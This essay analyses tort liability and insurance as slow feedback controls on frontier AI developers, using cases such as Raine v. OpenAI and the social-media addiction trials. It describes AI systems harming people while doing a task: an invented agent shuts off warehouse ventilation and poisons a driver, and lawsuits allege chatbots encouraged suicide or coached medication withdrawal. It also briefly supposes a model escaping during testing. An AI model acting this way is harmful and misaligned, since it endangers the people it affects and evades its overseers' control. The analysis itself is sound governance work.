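# Courts, Tort Liability and Insurance as Delayed Controls on Frontier AI Developers

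## In what sense are courts and insurers control loops?

Liability law determines who pays when one party injures another. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to cause less. In the United States, most liability law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract and lets a court award the victim a remedy. Liability insurance developed alongside this law. A company pays an insurer a regular fee, and the insurer pays part or all of what the company owes if it is found liable. Liability law and insurance both matter to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

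Courts and insurers act mostly after someone has been harmed, one case at a time, which is a problem because some of the harms people fear from advanced AI would be irreversible. Safety engineers have a vocabulary for controls of this kind, and it has been applied to AI before. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) brought the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents to AI governance and argued that AI policy proposals did not yet reflect its lessons.

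### The parts of a loop

In a chemical reactor whose pressure must stay below a limit, a gauge measures the pressure, and a controller, which may be a person or a computer, opens a valve if the reading is too high. The gauge then shows whether that worked. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for it. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of its current state and how it will respond. A wrong model can be fatal. People died after the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring with the car deck doors open, thinking they were shut.

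Every loop also has delays. The valve may open slowly, the pressure may fall slowly, and the gauge may update only occasionally. These delays limit how much of a disturbance the controller can remove, and a correction that arrives late enough can make things worse.

Control loops can be nested. In the Ontario water system that Leveson describes, the chlorine left in the water gives operators a quick sign of contamination, and sample analysis gives them a slower but more accurate one. With AI, the loops are nested across organisations. Engineers who watch a released model and patch it are running an inner loop. A court or an insurer runs an outer loop, which acts only on the company and not on the model. It can change how much the company loses by running its inner loops badly.

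All of this is feedback, in which something happens, somebody observes it, and conduct changes in response. Feedforward changes conduct in anticipation. A developer might add a safeguard because a lawsuit cost it money, which is feedback, or because it foresees that one could, which is feedforward. Liability can work in both ways, and much depends on how strong the anticipatory effect is.

### Where the safety engineers put courts and insurers

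Jens Rasmussen did much to develop the idea that a whole society controls its hazards through stacked loops. The main diagram in Rasmussen (1997), *Risk management in a dynamic society*, runs from government down through regulators and associations, the company, its management and its staff to the hazardous work itself. Laws, rules and plans travel down, and incident reports travel up. The diagram has no box for courts or insurers. Rasmussen writes that society seeks to control safety "through the legal system", but he then discusses legislation, not lawsuits.

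Insurers do appear in his map of the shipping industry, which he drew from accidents to supertankers and car ferries, but as a control that had stopped working. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, he notes, underwriters and national administrations were "neutralised by competition". That is a reason for caution about proposals to use insurers as private regulators of a competitive industry.

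Leveson's general diagram of safety control puts courts and insurance companies on the level between the legislature and the company, alongside regulators, industry associations and unions. Regulations, standards, case law and legal penalties flow down from that level. Accident and incident reports flow up on the side of the diagram that covers systems in operation. Courts are something of a fallback in her account, since she says people tend to turn to the legal system where no regulator has authority and the public has no other way to make managers care about safety.

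Rasmussen's argument about drift explains why a fallback might be needed. Companies under competitive pressure save effort and money wherever they can, so they drift toward the edge of safe operation. A safety campaign can counter this drift, but only while it continues. By that standard, lawsuits are a poor counterweight because they happen only occasionally, and annual insurance premiums look better.

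### Tort and insurance in plain terms

Tort law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty does not come from a contract (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024), so a company owes it to strangers it foreseeably puts at risk as well as to its customers. The ordinary claim is negligence, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that the defendant owed a duty, that it breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did real damage. Strict liability does not depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. For example, someone who stores explosives in a populated area may have to pay for the damage from an explosion however careful they were.

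The "reasonable care" standard is deliberately vague. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and that workplace law coped with technology that changed faster by adding a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Negligence law has the same advantage because nobody has to write the rule before the technology exists. But a developer may learn what reasonable care required only when a court rules on an injury that has already happened.

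A winning plaintiff gets compensatory damages, which cover the loss, and occasionally punitive damages, which punish and deter. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. In discovery, which takes place before trial, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Most viable claims never reach judgment because the parties settle, meaning the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the suit.

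The premium is the price of an insurance policy. The deductible is the first part of any loss, which the policyholder pays, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a named kind of loss that the policy doesn't cover. At renewal, usually once a year, the insurer can change any of these terms or decline to renew. A standing concern is moral hazard, which means that a company has less reason to be careful once someone else bears the loss.

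Insurers look like controllers because they have tools against moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists deductibles, premiums priced to the individual risk, monitoring, conditions on coverage, and refusal to insure or to pay. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, quotes the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. They compare insurers to regulators because insurers assess risks and judge which precautions are worth taking, and to courts because insurers verify harms and work out who caused them.

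| | What is observed | What action is available | What triggers it | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court damages | One plaintiff's injury, plus whatever discovery turns up about the defendant's conduct | An order to pay compensatory and sometimes punitive damages | An injury that has already happened | The injured person, relatives or a group of victims |
| Court orders | Evidence that a wrong is continuing or about to happen | An order to stop or change the conduct, if need be before trial | A continuing or threatened harm | A person who is harmed or threatened, or a public official such as a state attorney general |
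| Insurance | The company's answers on its application, audits, its record of claims | A change of premium, deductible, limit, exclusion or condition; refusal of cover | An application, a renewal or a claim | The company that wants cover; the insurer at renewal |

### One injury, followed round

Suppose a warehouse owner tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to cut the electricity bill. The agent, which has access to the building's controls, switches off the ventilation fans at night while gas-powered forklifts are still running. A visiting delivery driver collapses with carbon monoxide poisoning and never fully recovers.

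She first has to learn that an AI agent switched off the fans, and people in her position may not. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. In the invented case, her lawyer does find out and sues the developer for negligence. In discovery, the developer hands over a test log showing that an earlier version of the agent had disabled safety equipment to save power. Nobody had followed this up, which makes it harder for the developer to deny breach. Causation is still arguable, because the warehouse owner gave the agent control of the fans. Neither side wants to risk a jury trial, so they settle for $2 million.

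The developer's policy has a deductible of $250,000 and a limit of $10 million, so the developer pays $250,000 and the insurer pays the other $1.75 million. At renewal, the insurer raises the premium from $400,000 to $600,000. It also makes cover conditional on the agent asking a human before switching off any safety equipment. The developer's engineers add that step, and the fans stay on in the next warehouse.

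The insurer would have heard of the claim when the driver sued and could have changed its terms at the next renewal without waiting for the settlement, so the insurance loop can run faster than the court's. The developer may have withdrawn the model that hurt the driver long before anyone paid her, in which case the correction applies to a successor. The test log shows that the inner loop had caught the fault before anybody was hurt, so the lawsuit gave the company a reason to act on a problem it had already recorded.

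### Where the analogy strains

Courts and insurers fit the control-loop model least well in their goals. The reactor's controller keeps pressure within a limit, whereas a court decides whether a particular defendant owes a particular plaintiff anything, and how much. Compensation and justice are ends in themselves for a court, so a judgment that pays the driver in full achieves much of its purpose even if no developer changes its conduct. No one sets a tolerable rate of AI injuries for the courts to steer toward. There is also no single controller, because each American state has its own tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to gun makers, whose liability for mass shootings differs significantly from state to state. An insurer does have something like a single target, but that target is profit, and harm that exceeds the policy limit or falls under an exclusion costs it nothing.

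Courts also study accidents for a different purpose than engineers do. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the purpose of studying an accident is to learn how to build safer systems, "not identifying whom to punish". A tort plaintiff has to identify a defendant and show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Rasmussen warns that this kind of search easily goes wrong. People at work often break written rules, often for sensible reasons, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke one. Investigators then blame a train driver or a plant operator while the pressures that produced the accident continue. Yet Rasmussen's evidence for drift includes court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, so legal proceedings evidently can uncover the deeper causes.

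Courts may also lack a good model of the process they are controlling, because judges and juries may not know enough to say whether a developer tested an AI model properly. They can rely on industry standards and expert witnesses, but many of the leading experts have close professional and social ties to the companies. Observation is at least as unreliable. As Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." In tort law, that channel consists of the people who were hurt, worked out why, and found it worth suing. Negligence law can degrade this channel, since a developer may avoid investigating or documenting a risk for fear that the record will later help a plaintiff.

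### Why irreversible harm is the hard case

*Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes passive controls, such as a containment vessel, which protect simply by being there, from active controls, which must detect a hazard, measure it, diagnose it and respond before the loss occurs. A suit for damages begins only after an injury, so it can only be a control on later injuries. For delivery drivers and warehouses this is tolerable, if grim, because there will be other warehouses and the correction will protect the people in them. If society does not recover from the first accident, there will be no later ones for a lawsuit to prevent.

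Rasmussen reached much the same point from industrial experience, sorting hazards by how often accidents happen and how much each one destroys. Where accidents are small and frequent, as in ordinary workplaces, managers can use accident statistics to guide safety measures. For rarer and larger accidents, such as air crashes and hotel fires, industries have improved safety by studying the latest disaster and fixing what caused it. Society tolerates so few accidents like nuclear meltdowns that past ones cannot guide design, so designers have to predict how an accident would unfold and build several independent defences against it. Tort law and insurance pricing belong with the first two approaches, because both adjust in response to losses.

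Most AI harms seem likely to be small and frequent, and for those a slow loop seems far better than none. But Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, argue that where hazards change frequently, risk management can no longer rest on responses to past accidents, and this would hold for moderate harms too. The nuclear approach does not obviously suit general-purpose AI either. Rasmussen reserves it for well-defined hazards in tightly coupled plants, where analysts can trace in advance how an accident would unfold.

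That leaves two ways for courts and insurers to bear on a catastrophe before it happens. One is feedforward control, in which the developer takes care now because it can foresee its liability. This weakens when the liability would exceed the company's assets. The other is to learn from warning incidents, limited harms that reveal the risk of a much larger one. Nuclear operators do something similar when they check each defence separately in operation, so they can find a weak one without waiting for all of them to fail together. Courts have no such routine checks and can award damages over a warning incident only if it injured someone who then sues. An insurer will know of a near miss only if it asks or the policyholder tells it.

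## What can a frontier AI developer be sued for today?

The delivery driver in the warehouse example sued only for negligence. Real plaintiffs usually plead several claims, because each has its own requirements and a judge may reject some. Most of the injury suits against AI developers so far concern chatbots, and many concern suicides. The most informative is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI.

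### The claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft his suicide note. They blame changes OpenAI made to its rules. They say ChatGPT used to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The dates matter for causation, but they are inconsistent, since his parents say later in the complaint that the refusal rule ended in February 2025. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

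Two of the Raines' seven claims are for strict product liability, so they don't depend on whether OpenAI was careless. The Raines invoke both of California's tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, and it fails the second if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, plaintiffs usually point to a safer design that the maker could have used. The Raines point to OpenAI's old refusal rule and to the hard refusals that ChatGPT still gave when users asked for copyrighted material.

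The other strict liability claim is failure to warn. It requires that OpenAI knew about a danger, or could have known about it given the science of the time, and did not adequately warn of it. The Raines argue that a warning would have let them supervise or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT.

Two further claims allege negligence over the same design and missing warnings, so they concern the company's conduct rather than the product. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted a human. If a jury accepted the monitoring allegation, it would also support the Raines' claim for punitive damages,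 which alleges "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

The last three claims depend on the others or offer a different remedy. A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own loss. A survival action lets the estate bring the claim the dead person could have brought, which here includes Adam's suffering before he died. Only the wrongful death claim requires proof that the defendant's wrong caused the death. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. A private plaintiff who lost money to such a practice can recover it and ask for an injunction, but can't get damages. Adam had a paid subscription, so the sum would be small, but an injunction could change how ChatGPT works.

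Some of the later plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law stands in for proof that the defendant took too little care. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes a breakdown of eight early suits by the lawyers who wanted to combine them. Four of the eight rely on California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those also relies on manslaughter. These are civil suits, and nobody has charged OpenAI with either crime in them. But it is harder to show that a company and its chatbot acted deliberately than that they were careless.

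### Is a model a product?

Strict product liability applies to products, not services, and software has never clearly been either. The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. This was a ruling on the pleadings, in which the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim.

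Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided in Garcia's case. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the chatbot counted as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side article, treats the question as still open after the ruling. The difference matters little in practice, because a ruling on the pleadings decides only that a claim can go on, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

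OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California litigation. In October 2026 it went further, arguing in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all, "much less a defective one" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If a court accepted the "service" label, it would probably end the Raines' two strict liability claims, which they could win without proving carelessness. Their negligence claims could survive, because people who provide services also owe reasonable care, so the commentary in National Law Review seems to go too far in predicting that the label would be dispositive.

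Even if a model is a product, the design tests fit it awkwardly. OpenAI's engineers don't write ChatGPT's replies, and training can produce behaviour that no one chose, so it may be hard to identify the defective design decision. Plaintiffs have responded by pointing to rules that OpenAI did write. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behaviour. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers infer from this difference that OpenAI knew how to build the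 stronger kind of limit.

This argument is clever, but it only partly supports the plaintiffs' case. Refusing all requests for song lyrics does users little harm, whereas refusing all discussion of medication or suicide might turn away people whom the conversation would have helped. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI can cite the harm to those people as a reason against a blanket refusal.

### Causation, misuse and the terms of use

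OpenAI's answer to the Raines' suit, filed on 25 November 2025, centred on causation. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI argued a full reading of the chat history shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or to people he trusted more than 100 times.

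The Raines have to show that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, but it need not be the only one. The harder problem is that Adam took his own life. Courts have traditionally treated suicide, with exceptions, as a choice that breaks the chain between the defendant's conduct and the death. The Raines reply that a reasonable company would have foreseen a suicide and guarded against it. On that view, the 100 referrals help both sides, because they are evidence of a safeguard and also evidence that the system kept detecting the danger and continued the conversation.

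Causation looks easier to prove when the user followed advice and did not intend to be hurt. The parents of Sam Nelson, 19, allege that he died of an accidental overdose after ChatGPT coached him on combining drugs, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who claims that bad medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These plaintiffs still have to show that better answers would have changed the outcome.

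OpenAI's second defence in *Raine* is misuse. It attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, in a passage quoted in the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It cited its terms of use, which bar anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without the consent of a parent or guardian. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, answered that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Claims Journal reported.

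Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI very probably foresaw that teenagers would use a chatbot without permission. The misuse argument may be more useful for reducing an award than for preventing one, because California juries can divide the blame by percentage and reduce the damages to match. The terms of use offer little protection against claims by minors, who can usually back out of contracts, and even less against claims by third parties, who never agreed to them.

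### Free speech and Section 230

A chatbot harms people through what it writes, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits courts' power to impose liability for speech. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but, according to National Law Review, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was protected speech. The company could have raised the argument again with more evidence if the case had continued.

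Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many suits over their users' posts. It fits chatbots such as ChatGPT badly because they compose their own replies, and according to the commentary in National Law Review, the defence is highly unlikely to succeed.

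The closest test of both defences before a jury involved social media. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded her millions of dollars. The companies asked the judge to set the verdict aside on both grounds, and the judge refused on 9 June 2026. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", as quoted in Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

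Plaintiffs suing OpenAI frame their cases in the same way. The Raines complain about ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and its tendency to prolong conversations. But design and content are harder to separate here, because much of the Raines' case depends on particular sentences that ChatGPT wrote to Adam, whereas an endless feed could harm a teenager whatever is in it. If Meta wins on free speech, OpenAI will have a useful precedent. A win for Meta on Section 230 would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI's own product generated the text.

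### Losses without a physical injury

Under the economic loss rule, someone who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage generally can't recover the loss from a stranger in negligence. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost trade when a huge gas leak drove residents away. One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread from business to business with no obvious limit.

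An AI-assisted attack that stopped card payments for a week might cost shops and their suppliers billions of dollars without causing any physical damage. Under the rule, most of those businesses would have no negligence claim against the developer. The developer's own customers could sue under their contracts, but technology contracts usually cap the supplier's liability. The developer would therefore not have to pay for much of the harm, even though it could have prevented it.

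Psychological harm raises a similar difficulty. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed an addiction suit against the gambling company DraftKings, holding that product liability in that state requires a physical injury. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq offer the ruling as a model for AI companies, but it doesn't bind California courts. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two plaintiffs sued there in October 2026 over what they call AI-induced psychosis. A plaintiff who survived months of delusions may still have a harder case than the family of someone who died.

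### What judges and juries have decided

*Raine* has not reached trial, and the rulings so far concern how to organise the litigation. In early February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). That August, the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' case (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

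One of the 12 suits is about someone who was killed by a user → the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate brought it.

Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court that December. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that suit because of the earlier suit over Adams's death, and he refused on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's. He did not rule on whether it caused either death. The two suits are still a useful test because the same conversations led to one claim for the user and another for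 a bystander.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports five private complaints and eight from state attorneys general in one week of October 2026, in addition to an earlier suit by Florida. The number of suits is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI did wrong than of how much it may have to spend on lawyers.

No jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused anyone physical harm. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as unsettled. The social media verdict is the closest thing to a precedent, but it concerned a different kind of product.

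### Misuse, autonomous action and stolen weights

All these claims work best when a released product physically injures its user. Most of the catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI don't follow this pattern, and the claims work less well as more people's decisions come between the developer and the harm.

Of the scenarios, misuse by a third party most closely resembles a pending case. Victims and relatives of victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI has argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field) and that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their suits, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended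 FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A second group of suits, over a mass shooting in Canada, raises the question of a duty to warn. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a federal court in California it should not have to meet the same standard. That argument has some force, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker if the company's own monitoring had already identified the user as dangerous.

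Liability for a biological attack would depend heavily on what the model contributed. OpenAI's "factual information" argument is strong if the attacker could have found the same facts in a library, but much weaker if the model solved problems that would otherwise have stopped him. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded in a 2024 primer on tort liability for the research organisation RAND that developers face significant exposure over misuse, but that courts' treatment of it is uncertain and could differ markedly between states.

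When an AI system acts autonomously, no criminal comes between the developer and the harm, which ought to make causation simpler. A model can't be a defendant, so a court has to decide which person or company failed to take care. The federal appeals court for the western states took a similar approach to a hacking statute in August 2026. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law* (2026), the court held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" that the statute covers, though it can still be unclear which person. California also now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

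Negligence fits this scenario fairly well, particularly if the developer itself was running the model and its tests had shown similar behaviour before. Strict product liability may not fit at all. Plaintiffs normally plead that the product was already defective when it left the maker's control and reached the user, as the Raines do with GPT-4o, but a model that escapes during internal testing has never gone on sale. Plaintiffs could instead seek strict liability on the ground that training or testing such a model is abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives, though this would be a new step for the courts.

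Existing tort claims fit harm from stolen weights worst. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Product liability has the same problem as before, since the developer never supplied the model, and the thief may have altered it. In negligence, the victim has to show that the developer is liable despite two intervening crimes, the theft and whatever the thief or a later buyer did with the model.

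A third party's wrongdoing doesn't always defeat a negligence claim. California courts don't usually hold drivers responsible for leaving the keys in a car that a thief then crashes, but in 1955 the state's Supreme Court found that the owners of an unattended bulldozer had a duty to guard against people starting it, partly because a runaway bulldozer is so dangerous. Someone harmed by the use of a stolen frontier model would want to argue that the model is more like the bulldozer than the car, but would first have to find out whose model it was.

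## How long does it take for a harm to change a developer's conduct?

In the warehouse example, a driver's injury eventually led the developer's engineers to add a confirmation step. The loop delay is the time between the injury and that change. When the loop runs through a court, the injured person first has to work out what caused the injury and find a lawyer who will file a suit. A judge then rules on the pleadings, discovery follows, and a jury hears the case if the two sides don't settle. The loser can then appeal, and usually doesn't have to pay until the appeal is over.

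### Working out the cause

Court statistics count from filing, so they leave out the time before a lawsuit, which can be the longest part of the delay. Clarence Borel, an American insulation worker, handled asbestos for 33 years before he sued its manufacturers in 1969. He had died by the time an appeals court upheld his win in 1973, a ruling that opened the way to mass asbestos litigation. Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, but no American state sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers until 1994. Most states settled in 1998. Individual smokers had sued since the 1950s, mostly without success. Rose Cipollone sued in 1983, and in 1988 a jury awarded her widower $400,000. An appeals court threw out the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992.

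A company can lengthen this stage by keeping quiet. Facebook knew in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data, but the public learned of it only in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. On 21 October 2026, almost eleven years after Facebook found out, a New Mexico judge ordered its parent company, Meta, to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy. Meta says it will appeal.

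Chatbot cases can start much sooner, because the conversations usually survive and relatives can read them. The Raines sued less than five months after Adam died. A victim of AI-assisted fraud has no record of the fraudster's conversations with the model.

### From filing to trial

In federal civil cases, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months in the year to 30 June 2026, according to U.S. Courts statistics. It has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022. The median varies widely by court. It was 16.4 months in the Southern District of Florida and 17.9 in the Eastern District of Virginia, the two fastest districts in 2025 (Tata, 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*). In Manhattan's federal court, the median was 51.7 months.

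English county courts look quicker. Their larger claims took a median of 54.3 weeks to reach trial in early 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show*. The comparison is loose because a serious injury claim against a frontier developer might well go to the High Court instead.

U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition* shows that only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that closed in federal trial courts in the year to September 2025, about one in 240, ended at trial. The median time to close for all the cases was 15.6 months, so a typical settlement or dismissal comes much earlier than a verdict. But that median is unstable, falling from 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 to 6.9 months in the year to June 2026, probably because courts close mass claims in large batches.

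Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, which these figures don't cover. The best guide to those suits is the litigation over social media addiction.

### The social media cases

Kaley, whom the court papers call K.G.M., is a 20-year-old Californian who says she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She started on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *K.G.M. v. Meta et al*, an online encyclopedia article, and sued in 2023 at seventeen. Hers was the first test case among thousands of similar claims that California coordinated in Los Angeles. The main dates in that litigation were:

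| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs file a joint master complaint | 15 May 2023 | |
| Judge rules on the pleadings | 13 October 2023 | 5 months |
| Judge refuses to decide Kaley's case without a trial | November 2025 | About 25 months |
| Trial begins | 27 January 2026 | About 2 months |
| Jury returns its verdict | 25 March 2026 | 2 months |
| Judge refuses a new trial | Early June 2026 | 2 months |
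| Meta and YouTube appeal | July 2026 | 1 month |

The dates of the complaint and the trial come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks lawsuits against companies. The information on the November 2025 ruling comes from the think tank AEI. The two years after the pleadings, which the parties spent mainly in discovery, made up almost three-quarters of the time between the complaint and the verdict, so a faster case might well produce less information.

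Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded the plaintiff, Kaley, $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. Meta's share is $4.2 million, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The verdict matters mostly because it helps predict what the other claims might cost.

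The test cases are a noisy forecast of liability. The second test plaintiff, a minor from Florida, dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection, and Meta said it had paid him nothing, according to the Daily Journal. He had already settled confidentially with Google, TikTok and Snap. The forecast will change again if Meta wins its appeal. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) notes that the appeal could be lengthy.

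A separate set of suits by state governments produced a much larger correction. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, and by trial they were arguing that it had designed features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay to keep young users on its platforms (JURIST, *Meta disputes claims of deliberately addicting minors*, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, and in its second week Meta settled with 48 states for up to $18 billion. That total includes $12.7 billion spread over ten years and $5.3 billion that Meta will owe only if TikTok and YouTube reach comparable deals (Outlook India, *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States*, 2026).

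The settlement also requires Meta to limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., and mute notifications during school hours. These product changes came roughly three years after the states sued, but the last payment may not arrive until 2036. The earlier date matters more for a control loop, and money that arrives in 2036 affects Meta's conduct mainly because Meta already expects to pay it.

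Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the deal. A Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times reports that both rejected it, but WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share* counts only Florida, because New Mexico had already gone to trial over child safety and won $942 million. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" and is continuing the state's own suit, so its residents will wait longer for any result.

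The OpenAI suits that Judge Murphy coordinated in February 2026 are following the same California procedure. If they take as long to reach trial as the social media cases did after the master complaint, the first jury will sit around October 2028, three and a half years after Adam Raine's death. They could go faster because there are far fewer of them, and any of them could settle sooner.

### Seven-week leads and four-month doublings

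Three years is a normal wait for a trial but a very long time in AI development. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In 2026 it examined how long each top-scoring model had kept its lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the top spot by June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and it acknowledges that some differences are within the margin of error. Counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

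Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, instead measures the longest tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own, by how long those tasks would take a person. That length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

A two-year lawsuit would therefore span about 15 of Epoch's median leads. If task length doubles every four months, it would also span six doublings, a 64-fold increase. Anthropic's examples suggest even faster growth, from four-minute tasks for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, a factor of 180. If the four-month trend lasted for the 33.7 months that the median federal case takes to reach trial, task length would grow by a factor of more than 300. The trend may not last that long. Anthropic thinks a slowdown is unlikely, but it acknowledges that growth could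 flatten or that chips and electricity could run short.

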